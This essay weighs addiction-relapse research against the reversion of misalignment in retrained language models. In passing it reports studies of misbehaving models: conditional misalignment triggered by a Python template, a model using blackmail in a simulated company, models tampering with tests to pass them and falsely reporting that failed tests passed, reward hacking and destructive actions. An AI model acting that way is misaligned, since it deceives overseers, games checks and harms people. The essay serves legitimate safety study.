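# Where the analogy between addiction relapse and the reversion of retrained AI models breaks down

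## What relapse means in people and reversion in retrained models

Relapse is a person's return to an earlier pattern of drug use after a period without it. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* quotes a 1926 report to Britain's Ministry of Health that called relapse "the rule and permanent cure the exception". AI developers now see something that looks similar when they train a bad behaviour out of a model, the model passes its tests, and the behaviour later returns. Addiction researchers have studied relapse for about a century, and their findings may help developers. Whether a particular finding applies to models depends on what brings the behaviour back, which differs between people and models even in simple cases.

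In the 1990s, heroin users who went through detoxification at one residential clinic in Ireland were usually using again within days of returning home. Smyth, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Lapse and relapse following inpatient treatment of opiate dependence*, interviewed 109 former patients. Within a week of discharge, 64 (59%) had gone back to daily opiate use, and 99 had done so at some point before the interview. Between the clinic and the relapse, the patients' surroundings had changed, as had the availability of the drug, the time since their last dose, and the state of their bodies, which had only just come off opiates.

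*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of reversion in a retrained model. The researchers trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant always supplies code with security holes and never warns the user. This training makes the model give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. They then trained it again on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and the harmful answers fell to nearly zero. When they asked the same questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, harmful answers came back at a rate of 0.41%, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o that had never been trained on the insecure code. The model was the same in both tests, and only the prompt had changed.

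### Lapse, relapse and extinction

A lapse is a single return to use after stopping; a relapse is a return to the earlier pattern. In the Irish study, a lapse meant any misuse of an opiate after discharge and a relapse meant daily use. Lyons (2010), in a summary also titled *Lapse and relapse following inpatient treatment of opiate dependence*, reports that 72 patients lapsed in the first week and 64 relapsed, so nearly everyone who lapsed that week returned to daily use. But a lapse does not always lead to relapse. Gossop, Green and colleagues (1989), in *Lapse, Relapse and Survival among Opiate Addicts after Treatment*, followed 80 people in Britain. Within six weeks of leaving treatment, 71% had used opiates, but at six months 45% were abstinent and living in the community.

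Brown (2025), in *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”*, uses exercise to illustrate the difference. Someone who has started exercising twice a week and then does nothing for a week has lapsed. If they miss several weeks in a row and end up completely inactive, they have relapsed. Brown works on severe problem behaviour such as self-injury, where clinicians need to tell the two apart because a lapse typically fades if the same treatment continues, while a relapse may require a different one.

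Researchers agree much less about how to measure a relapse. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* reports no consensus on an operational definition and favors treating relapse as a process rather than a single event. A review of smoking studies, *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, found that researchers defined lapses similarly but relapses very differently. Naeem, Rasheed and Ali (2026), in *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment*, pooled 61 studies. Some relied on patients' own reports, some on urine or breath tests, some on hospital readmissions and similar records, and the rest on a combination of these.

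Much of the evidence on how relapse works comes from animal studies. Their central procedure is extinction, in which a learned response declines because its reward or expected outcome stops coming. A rat that presses a lever for an intravenous drug will press less and less once the experimenter stops the drug. The original learning survives extinction (most researchers think extinction adds a competing memory), and the response can return in several ways. Goode and Maren (2018), in *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models*, classify these types of relapse by trigger, and four of them matter most for a comparison with models.

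Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished response after time has passed, with nothing else changed. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes how Pavlov saw it in his dogs. The dogs learned to salivate at a metronome that signaled food, then stopped when the food no longer came. After a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again.

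Renewal depends on place. Rats that have learned to give themselves heroin in one chamber, then undergone extinction in another, seek the drug again when returned to the first. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, liken this to patients who leave treatment and go back to where they used to take drugs.

Reinstatement and reacquisition are easy to confuse because both involve a new encounter with the reward. In reinstatement, a rat that has stopped pressing a lever is given a single reward without having to press for it, and starts pressing again. In reacquisition, pressing the lever earns the reward again, and the animal relearns the habit, usually faster than it learned it the first time. In an experiment that Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe, rats that relearned to work for alcohol would also work harder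 for it than they had when they first learned.

The term "reinstatement" can mislead people reading across fields. Addiction researchers have long used it for almost any return of drug seeking, so a paper on "context-induced reinstatement" is usually about renewal. The narrow sense, a return after new exposure to the drug or other original outcome, is more useful here because it specifies a cause.

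Applying findings from rats to human patients also requires an extrapolation, even before any comparison with AI models. The Irish patients abstained and did not go through extinction as the rats did, which would have meant injecting and feeling no effect. Goode and Maren note that the brain mechanisms of relapse may differ with the procedure used to reduce the behaviour, so findings from extinguished rats may not hold for patients who abstained.

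### Weights, context and the three routes to reversion

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains that training sets these weights by having the model predict the next word or piece of a word. The training program scores each prediction and uses the score to adjust the weights slightly. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller set of examples chosen to show the behaviour the developer wants. Retraining means training an existing model further to change how it behaves, usually by fine-tuning. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed while the model answers.

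The context changes from one answer to the next. It is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it retrieves. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its Claude models compares the context window to a "working memory". An instance is one run of a model on one context, and a company can run many instances at once from the same weights. Anthropic describes conversations through its programming interface as stateless, meaning that a new request includes nothing from an earlier one unless the caller sends the earlier text again.

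The insecure-code result is an example of emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first. The damage was easy to undo, at least by the paper's test. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code brought a model that had learned from insecure code down to 0% misaligned answers. The Python template shows why such a score may not mean the misalignment is gone. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment that remained in their model conditional, because it appears only when the context resembles the earlier bad training data.

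Reversion is the reappearance, in a model retrained to drop a behaviour, of that behaviour. It can happen by three routes.

The Python template changed the context but not the weights. Any user can accidentally cause a reversion like this with one message, and it does not appear in a fresh conversation without the cue. Among the laboratory forms of relapse, renewal looks closest to this.

Further training is different because it changes the weights. A business may fine-tune a retrained model on its own documents, or the developer may add a round of training for some unrelated skill. OpenAI's 120 examples suggest how little data can change a model's behaviour, and the change could be for the worse, since fine-tuning caused the bad behaviour in the first place. A reversion caused by further training affects every instance that runs on the new weights, and it lasts until somebody trains the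 model again or restores the old weights. If the new examples reward the old behaviour, the process resembles reacquisition.

The remaining route to reversion is the buildup of text in the context, which leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that each user message and answer stays in the context as a conversation continues. When the space runs out, an application can ask the model for a summary and continue from that, a step that Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* calls compaction. A bad answer early in a long task therefore becomes part of the input for the next answer, and a summary can preserve its influence after the original words are gone. Deleting the accumulated text removes that influence. This is also a change of context, but it is treated separately here because the model's own output causes the change, so a first slip could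 lead to a second.

Spontaneous recovery fits none of these, because storing a model's weights on a disk for a year before giving them the same context does not change the weights.

### Why "relapse rate" does not carry over

In people, a relapse rate is the share of patients who relapse within a given period. Researchers disagree about what should count as relapse, but the unit is always a person. Reversion in retrained models is measured in a different unit.

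| Source | Figure | Unit | Span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons | 66% | patients who used any opiate | first week after discharge |
| Smyth and colleagues | 59% | patients who returned to daily use | first week after discharge |
| Gossop and colleagues | 71% | patients who used any opiate | first six weeks after discharge |
| Goode and Maren, citing an earlier report | 40–60% | patients who returned to active use | within a year of discharge |
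| Dubiński and colleagues | near 0% | misaligned answers | eight ordinary questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | 0.41% | misaligned answers | the same questions with the Python template |

The 0.41% figure comes from eight questions, each put 100 times to each of three separately trained models, so it represents about ten bad answers in 2,400. Two of the eight questions produced most of them. The figure is a rate per answer, not a rate over time. If nobody ever sent the template, the rate of bad answers would stay near zero indefinitely. If users sent a million such questions with the template, the same rate would produce about 4,100 bad answers but leave the model unchanged, whereas using heroin 4,100 times would change a patient.

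Further training requires a different measure, such as the number of new examples needed to bring the behaviour back, or the share of training runs in which it returns. For accumulated text, the measure could be the share of conversations in which the behaviour has appeared by the tenth or the hundredth turn. This is the closest to a clinical follow-up, with turns in place of days. A statement that a retrained model "relapses 5% of the time" could mean any of these, and none of them can be meaningfully compared with the 59% in Ireland.

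### Two earlier comparisons

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, compare a person in active addiction to a hypothetical AI agent that pursues a single goal regardless of the consequences. They draw on Mir-Montazeri's work as a doctor on a psychiatric ward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that such an agent would seek certain means whatever its goal, because they are useful for almost any goal. He lists five, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of them in people with addiction, including acquiring resources and protecting the goal from change. They also explain that someone who needs money or shelter from relatives who oppose the drug use has a reason to deceive them by appearing to share their aims.

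They also look for AI counterparts to addiction treatments, with mixed results. The counterpart to group therapy is a set of AI systems that monitor one another, which would work only if most of them already behaved well. In motivational interviewing, a therapist helps a patient weigh drug use against other things the patient values. This would work on an AI only if it had such other values, and they concede that giving it those values is essentially the alignment problem.

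The paper offers the analogy for use within established bounds and warns against extrapolating from it, because people with addiction and AI systems differ in several ways. Addiction tends to erode a person's abilities, which limits the harm they can do, but AI has no such limit by default. People with addiction are also human, so familiar norms and intuitions still apply to them, and these may mislead when the subject is a machine. The analogy also fits deception only loosely, since the technical account of a deceptive AI involves a threat of modification that patients do not obviously face. More important for retrained models, the comparison is mostly about agents that are still pursuing the bad goal, and it explains little about why a behaviour returns after treatment has apparently worked.

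In another forum post, a neuroscientist who has spent twenty years training rats and mice compared operant conditioning (training by reward and punishment) with the fine-tuning of language models. Some lessons from animal training carry over easily. A dog that learns to sit at a class in the park may not sit at home, because it cannot tell which part of the scene mattered. The suggested remedy is to vary the irrelevant details during training, which developers can do with prompts.

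The post's advice on extinction is more instructive because it had to be corrected. In its example, a puppy learns not to jump up at people, but starts again when nobody enforces the rule at home. The author first assumed that deployed models keep updating their weights in response to users, so good training might fade in the same way. After readers pointed out that weights generally stay fixed after release, the author revised the post and moved the ideas that depended on updating to the end of the list. The observation about puppies was sound, but it concerned a learner that keeps learning, so it applies to further training and not to a model that is only answering questions.

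### Three questions for each lesson

That correction suggests testing any lesson from relapse research by asking what mechanism supports it in people, whether a model has a counterpart to that mechanism, and whether anyone has measured the predicted effect in models. The last question matters most, because an effect measured in models does not depend on the analogy, and without such a measurement even a close analogy provides only a hypothesis.

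Naltrexone occupies the receptors through which opioids normally cause euphoria, so a patient who takes heroin while on it does not get the usual reward. Clinics prescribe it after detoxification. In *Predictors of Relapse after Inpatient Opioid Detoxification during 1-Year Follow-Up*, doctors in Amritsar, India, sent patients home on naltrexone once they had gone at least five to seven days without opioids.

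A model has no such receptors, and it receives no reward to block while it answers questions with fixed weights. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner propose editing whatever part of an AI acts as a reward system, if someone can first find and interpret it. The closest thing researchers have tried is in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. The team found a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger in misaligned models and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. They then pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction while it was answering. This is a kind of block, but it acts at a different point than naltrexone does. Naltrexone leaves the act possible but removes the reward, so a patient who uses anyway may learn that using no longer brings it. Damping the pattern makes the bad answer itself less likely, and the model learns nothing from this because its weights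 do not change.

The damping almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model that OpenAI had trained on insecure code, and did so less completely in one trained on bad legal information. But the researchers tested it on models that were still openly misaligned, not on retrained models that might revert. Whatever naltrexone does for patients therefore gives no reason to expect damping to prevent reversion. To find out whether it does, someone would have to retrain a model, apply the damping and send the model the Python template.

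## Withdrawal, craving and stress as causes that need a body

People who stop taking opioids after long use ache, sweat and sleep badly, and another dose ends this within minutes. A language model has no body that could go through withdrawal. How much this difference weakens the analogy depends on how much withdrawal contributes to relapse, and addiction researchers have disagreed about that for decades.

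### Using to escape a bad state

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain automatically counteracts any strong emotional state. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* (Koob, 2013) applies their theory to drugs. The user feels the sum of two responses. The drug first produces a pleasant response, the a-process. The brain then produces an opposing, unpleasant response, the b-process, which starts late, builds slowly and continues after the drug has worn off.

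Suppose the a-process adds 10 points to someone's mood and the b-process takes away 2. The person gets a high of 8, then a mild low of −2. Repeated use makes the b-process larger. Once it reaches 7, the same dose gives a high of only 3, then a low of −7. Taking another dose during that low relieves it. This is negative reinforcement, in which an act becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant.

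Koob argues that in heavy users, mood does not return to normal after a long enough wait, as it would if the b-process only balanced the a-process. They take the next dose before the b-process has faded, so each cycle starts from a lower point, and eventually the brain settles at a new, lower level. He calls this allostasis, or stability through change. *Impulsivity Derived From the Dark Side* describes the result as a persistent negative state that the drug relieves only partly.

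Koob attributes the state to reward circuits becoming less responsive and stress systems becoming more active, particularly those that use a signaling molecule called corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Some of his evidence comes from rats that work for small electrical pulses to the brain's reward pathway. During withdrawal from cocaine, opioids, nicotine or alcohol, the rats work only for stronger pulses, a change that can last up to a week. Drugs that block CRF prevent this change and the compulsive-looking drug taking that develops when rats have access to a drug for many hours a day.

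### Wanting a drug without liking it more

Robinson and Berridge proposed a different explanation in 1993, starting from a result that surprised them. They had expected rats without dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, to stop enjoying sugar. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas and never sought out food or drink, but still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Dopamine seemed to control how strongly an animal pursues a reward, not how much the animal enjoys it. Robinson and Berridge call this motivation "wanting", in quotation marks because it can occur without any conscious wish.

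Their theory of addiction adds two steps. First, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after the drug use ends. Second, learning ties the stronger reaction to whatever accompanied the drug, such as a pipe or a particular street. The system may be quiet between these cues, but when the person meets one, "wanting" surges, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before.

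In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some treatments for Parkinson's disease provide a more direct test because they stimulate dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop. A change in the patients' dopamine system was enough to start these urges, without their first becoming addicted to gambling and going through withdrawal.

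### How much of relapse withdrawal explains

Robinson and Berridge accept that many people use drugs to relieve withdrawal. But they object that if this were the main cause of addiction, relieving the distress would end the addiction, and detoxification often fails to do so. Koob answers that sensitized "wanting" may matter at first, but that the opposing processes then become sensitized too and supply a powerful second motive. Robinson and Berridge reply that the order is reversed, with tolerance and withdrawal hiding sensitization for days or weeks after heavy use stops, and sensitization re-emerging as they fade.

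Cocaine is a difficult case for the withdrawal account. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which people who had taken high doses had only modest, short-lived symptoms when they stopped. Over 28 days, the researchers found "no evidence of protracted mood or biological disruptions". The lack of lasting mood changes matters because a lack of bodily symptoms alone would not rule out the withdrawal account. *The Dynorphin/-Opioid Receptor System at the Interface of Hyperalgesia/Hyperkatifeia and Addiction* argues that the emotional part of withdrawal, which it calls hyperkatifeia, is separable from the bodily signs, so a drug with few physical withdrawal symptoms could still leave people miserable.

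People also relapse months or years after detoxification, when acute withdrawal is long over, so acute withdrawal is not a necessary cause of relapse. Some longer-lasting distress may still be involved, since Koob's theory predicts a low mood that outlasts detoxification.

The addiction researcher Marian Fischman described cocaine users whose behaviour neither pleasure nor relief seems to explain. In a laboratory, they could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose produced no feeling they could report and no detectable effect on the heart. They said that both buttons delivered placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as placebo, though they would not work for actual placebo. These were laboratory choices, not relapses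 after treatment, but they show that people can pursue a drug without noticing any effect from it.

Conscious craving predicts relapse, although it does not always precede it. Vafaie and Kober's meta-analysis, which Robinson and Berridge quote, found that a one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Doubling the odds would raise a 20% chance of using to 33%, not 40%. The association does not prove that craving causes drug use, because a bad week could increase both.

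Evidence from opioids gives the withdrawal account its strongest support and sensitization its weakest. *Neurobiology of opioid dependence in creating addiction vulnerability* notes that the early evidence for sensitization came mainly from stimulants. Critics also cite two brain-scan studies in which long-term heroin users showed no dopamine release after an opioid. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, respond that these people were on methadone, a long-acting opioid used in treatment, and had taken their last dose only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance could have hidden the effect. Morphine did release dopamine in people who had used opioids but were not dependent. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

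Opioid users may well have both motives. *Distinct µ-opioid ensembles trigger positive and negative fentanyl reinforcement* traces fentanyl's rewarding effect and the relief of withdrawal to different groups of brain cells. It also suggests that relief alone may not be enough to drive drug taking, but that it adds to the motive once a person is dependent. The most important point for the comparison with models is that withdrawal is not necessary for relapse, and the cocaine evidence supports this even if Koob is right about heroin.

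### Stress and place

In Koob's theory, active stress systems are part of the bad state that the user wants to escape, while in Robinson and Berridge's, stress mainly amplifies the response to a cue, as hunger makes the smell of food harder to ignore. On Robinson and Berridge's account, a stressed person is therefore in less danger if they meet no cues.

The two accounts conflict most directly over CRF. Koob treats its release as a source of distress, but Robinson and Berridge note that pleasant rewards such as food also trigger it. When experimenters stimulated CRF signals in certain brain areas, rats pursued rewards harder and sought out the stimulation instead of avoiding it. This might explain why some people reportedly relapse after happy events such as a promotion. CRF may still cause distress in some circumstances.

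Place can also act on the body. The psychologist Shepard Siegel argued that people and animals learn to expect a drug in the places where they usually take it, and that their bodies start to counteract the drug before it arrives. Some tolerance is therefore specific to a place. In a 1982 experiment, Siegel and his colleagues gave rats heroin in one room and a sugar solution in another over several weeks, then injected them with a much larger dose of heroin. The large dose killed about a third of the rats that got it in the room where they usually had heroin and about two-thirds of those that got it in the other room, though both groups had the same history with the drug. It killed nearly all the rats that had never had heroin.

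The same learning could contribute to relapse. If a former user returns to a place where they used to take the drug, the body may still prepare for it. If they then take nothing, the preparation has no drug effect to counteract and feels like withdrawal. Part of what looks like renewal when a patient goes home may therefore be a physical reaction to being there.

A prompt can change what a model does, but it does not make the model prepare for a drug's effects, because the model has none to counteract. If a patient relapses at home because the place brings on withdrawal-like symptoms, that gives no reason to expect a retrained model to revert when given an old prompt. The comparison is more promising if the patient relapses because the place brings back something learned there. Clinical observations of people who relapse at home usually cannot show which of these caused the relapse.

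### Gambling without craving

Software can develop addiction-like behaviour without a body. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), programs learned by trial and error to play a version of the computer game Snake with an added item that gave drug-like surges of reward. Under some reward settings, they developed behaviour that the paper calls addictive. But these programs were still learning as they played, so the result is relevant to further training and not to a language model that answers with fixed weights.

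In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights did not change. They gave six fairly small language models $100 each to play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, so the best choice was not to play. When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0–3% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, the rate rose to 5–72%, depending on the model.

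Larger bets alone could cause more bankruptcies, so the researchers ran a version in which the fixed bet equaled the highest bet the free players could make. Across three of the models, free players still went bankrupt more often on average. A further test on LLaMA-3.1-8B helps explain why. It went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5% when it chose one stake at the start and kept it, and 85% when it could choose again each round. With a fixed stake it usually stopped after its first loss, but with a free choice it played about 16 rounds.

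In a second game, the models could leave safely or choose among gambles that all lost money on average. Asking them to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also tended to raise the target as they played, a sign clinicians look for in problem gamblers.

In two of the models, Lee and colleagues then compared the internal activity during unusually bold bets with the activity during cautious ones, and treated the difference as a direction. Pushing the activity in that direction made the models bet a larger share of their money, and removing the direction made them bet less. The researchers had used a different direction to read how aggressively a model was betting, but pushing the activity along it did not change the bets. A signal can therefore predict risky behaviour without causing it, and the same may be true of craving.

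The researchers use "addiction-like" only for the pattern of behaviour and do not claim that the models experience craving or withdrawal. Nothing in the experiment resembles a b-process either. Losses add up in the text of a game and affect the next bet, but each new game starts without them.

Such results also have a simpler possible explanation. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave. A model could chase its losses because stories about gamblers usually continue that way, without any process like the one in a gambler. They audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled this out.

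Schulz and Scheuber also show how to check whether a model's answers could come from knowledge of how people respond. In an earlier study, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious ones if a relaxation text followed. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's answers could therefore have come from such knowledge, though this does not prove that they did.

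Lee and colleagues added an example of a player who raises the stakes to the prompt, and it increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. They conclude that imitation explains little of the effect. But this only tests whether models copy that example, and they could still have learned the pattern from their training text. The behaviour is real on either explanation, but its cause is uncertain, so it is unclear whether models have the mechanism that a treatment for gamblers acts on.

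### The "desperation" signal

The closest thing to a felt drive reported in a language model comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), when Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, the model used blackmail in 72% of runs in a simulated company, up from 22%. Doing the opposite reduced blackmail to zero. Strengthening "desperate" also increased reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the task. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning internal states that affect behaviour as emotions do, whether or not the model feels anything.

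The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts through an episode. They see no such reorganization in Claude, only a pattern that influences the next output as any other part of the context does. They argue that a crowd can be afraid collectively without having a single body, and that a language model could in principle qualify too, so they do not object on the grounds that Claude has no body.

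*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the same signal might represent the situation and not the emotion, because the stories about desperate people it was extracted from are also stories about people running out of options. Anthropic found that in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the desperation signal rises as the model fails at a task and falls when it finds a shortcut. Relief could explain this, but so could a signal that simply tracks whether a way forward is available. In one case, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The signal fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and patterns for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

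Peiris also notes that strengthening positive emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, while strengthening negative ones made it more cautious. If distress were a general cause of bad behaviour, the opposite should happen. But different emotions could have different effects, and Peiris concedes that the published results fit both readings. Measuring the emotion patterns while a model is hiding something would be one way to tell the readings apart. If those patterns stay flat while other signals of concealment are strong, monitoring for desperation would miss that kind of misbehaviour.

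A newer experiment comes closer to the idea of a growing deficit. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, to look for a pattern that represents a task going badly. They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The pattern strengthened over the ten turns before the model cheated, then fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks after the model had tampered with the tests. The pattern stayed strong in runs where the model kept failing honestly.

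This looks a lot like negative reinforcement, with a bad state that builds up until a forbidden act relieves it. The pattern also seems to affect the behaviour. On one task Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, and moderately weakening the pattern reduced the rate to 39%. Weakening "desperation" by the same amount reduced it only to 64%. Weakening the pattern much more stopped the cheating, but the model then often reported that failed tests had passed.

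The resemblance has limits. No single level of the pattern triggered cheating, since most honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated. The researchers' changes to the pattern were about ten times larger than its natural rise, so it probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was just as strong in honest failures as in cheating runs. Peiris's objection also applies here, because a task stops going badly, in a sense, once the tests pass. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the pattern into an emotional part and a part about the task, the emotional part reduced cheating more. That is some evidence against a purely situational reading, but they had identified the emotional part from emotion patterns too, so it may be ambiguous in the same way.

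The cause of the bad state also differs. In opponent-process theory, earlier drug use creates the low that later drug use relieves. Qwen's "going badly" pattern came from failed attempts at the task, not from earlier cheating, and a new conversation would begin without those failures. Even so, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues warn that if a model cheats to end a run of failures and training rewards the result, the training could strengthen the link between pressure and cheating.

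### What the lack of a body rules out

Relapse in people depends at most partly on a bodily need, as relapse to cocaine shows. The lack of a body is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot relapse.

The argument does rule out a deficit that grows between uses. A b-process continues after the drug has gone, which requires something in the person to keep changing. Nothing in a retrained model changes between answers, so going a month without giving a harmful answer leaves it no worse off. Treatments that work by easing or preventing withdrawal, such as a daily dose of methadone, therefore have no counterpart for retrained models.

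Cue-driven return does not need such a deficit. In Robinson and Berridge's account, it needs a lasting change from past experience and a cue that triggers the response. The GPT-4o that Dubiński and colleagues retrained had counterparts to both. The insecure code had a lasting effect on the model, and the Python template triggered it.

Even without a body, a model might also respond more strongly to a cue after repeated failure, as a person does under stress. The experiments on desperation and failure did not test this, because they did not use models retrained to drop a behaviour. A direct test would send the Python template to the retrained GPT-4o both at the start of a conversation and after twenty failed attempts at a task. If harmful answers became more common after the failures, and failures without the template had little effect, the result would match Robinson and Berridge's account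 of stress.

Even a close match would leave out much of what "wanting" leads people to do. Someone with an addiction will find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, often solving new problems every day to get the drug. The retrained GPT-4o gave harmful answers when a prompt contained the Python template, but it did nothing to obtain the template, which had to come from the person writing the prompt.

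## One continuous memory compared with copies that start afresh

A patient who leaves a clinic remembers the drug, the treatment and what has happened since, whereas a language model with fixed weights retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it. This difference matters most for findings about the passage of time, because in people and animals a response can return or even grow stronger as time passes, without any particular event to cause it.

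### What time alone does

Spontaneous recovery, which Pavlov saw in his dogs, is easy to produce in people. In *Selective maintenance of negative memories as a mechanism of spontaneous recovery*, Berwian, Pisupati and colleagues (2024) showed online participants pictures of a moon and a candle. A recorded scream followed the moon half the time and never followed the candle. In the extinction phase, the researchers showed the moon 18 times without the scream. They then gave participants a different task for about 15 minutes and showed the moon again. For 127 of the 213 people, expectation of the scream after the moon was now over 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than at the end of extinction, with no such rise for the candle.

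Psychologists disagree about the cause. Pavlov thought an animal gradually stops processing a signal it meets repeatedly, but starts again after a rest. Mark Bouton treats time as a kind of setting, so an animal that learns a signal is harmless during one period is less sure of it later. Berwian and colleagues propose that people go over bad memories more than neutral ones, so the memory of the scream fades more slowly than the memory of the harmless moons. Their model of this process was the only one to reproduce the amount of recovery they saw, though a simpler model in which all memories fade at the same rate fitted 151 of the 213 people better. The researchers also could not tell from the data whether bad memories fade slowly or safe ones fade quickly.

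Outside the laboratory, delays often coincide with other setbacks. Someone who has replaced drug use with a job may lose the job, which could lead to resurgence, the return of an extinguished response when a newer one is no longer rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, tested resurgence together with a delay. Eighty students in Mexico played a computer game in which they had to destroy planes. For 12 trials, clicking one key destroyed the plane. For the next 24, that key did nothing and a second key worked. The students then took a four-trial test in which the first key still did nothing. Two groups of 20 took the test immediately and two took it after 48 hours. At each time, the second key still worked for one group but not for the other.

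Averaged over the four trials, students clicked the old key more after the delay, and also when the second key stopped working. Those who faced both changes clicked the old key most, about 19.7 times a minute. The rates for the two groups that faced only one change add up to 21.6, so the effects were roughly additive. On the first test trial, neither change had a reliable effect by itself. The second key's failure probably had no reliable effect then because students had to discover during the test that the key no longer worked.

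Recovery of this kind is usually partial. In an earlier version of the game that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe, extinction reduced shooting from over 100 responses a minute to under 20, and two days later the rate had climbed back above 40. In incubation of craving, by contrast, the response to drug cues becomes stronger than it was just after the last dose, without any extinction beforehand. According to *Neurobiology of the incubation of drug craving* (2024), clinicians suspected this in cocaine users in the 1980s, and researchers later found a similar effect in rats.

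In *Persistent vulnerability to heroin relapse across the adult lifespan in rats*, Madangopal, Drake and colleagues (2026) tracked rats' vulnerability to relapse for over a year. The rats learned that pressing a lever delivered heroin after one light came on, but not after another. The researchers then took the heroin away and tested the rats after 1, 21, 60, 120, 200, 300 and 385 days, with 30 trials for each light. The 20 rats in the analysis responded to the heroin light more on days 21 and 60 than on day 1, and lever presses peaked on day 21. On day 385, the 13 remaining rats still pressed more after the heroin light than after the other.

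Cocaine seeking peaked later, at 60 days, in Madangopal, Tunstall and colleagues (2019), *Discriminative stimuli are sufficient for incubation of cocaine craving*. Rats trained in the same way to work for food pellets sought food most on day 1 and less after that. But seeking can also increase over time for a reward that isn't a drug. In *Opioid and Sucrose Craving Are Accompanied by Unique Behavioral and Affective Profiles*, rats sought both heroin and sucrose more after 30 days than after one.

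Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a year without drugs, so the human evidence is weaker. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA, 2017) describes a study in which Muhammad Parvaz and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 76 people with cocaine addiction while they looked at photographs of the drug. The participants had been abstinent for two days, a week, a month, six months or a year. A signal that reflects attention to emotionally important things was stronger in the one-month and six-month groups than in the others. But the participants' own average rating of how much they wanted cocaine, on a scale from 0 to 5, was lower at six months (1.0) than at two days (about 3.4).

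The original report, *Incubation of cue-induced craving in adults addicted to cocaine measured by electroencephalography* (2016), suggests that the brain signal may indicate relapse risk better than self-reports do, but says this needs testing. The five groups also contained different people, with only about ten in the one-year group. People who manage a year without cocaine may have differed from the rest from the start.

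Results for other drugs are mixed. In *Effects of Length of Abstinence on Decision-Making and Craving in Methamphetamine Abusers*, methamphetamine users reported that craving in response to cues rose over the first three months of abstinence and then fell, while craving without cues declined. The systematic review *Opioid craving does not incubate over time in inpatient or outpatient treatment* found no such rise in opioid patients. Incubation of opioid craving is well established in rats but uncertain in people.

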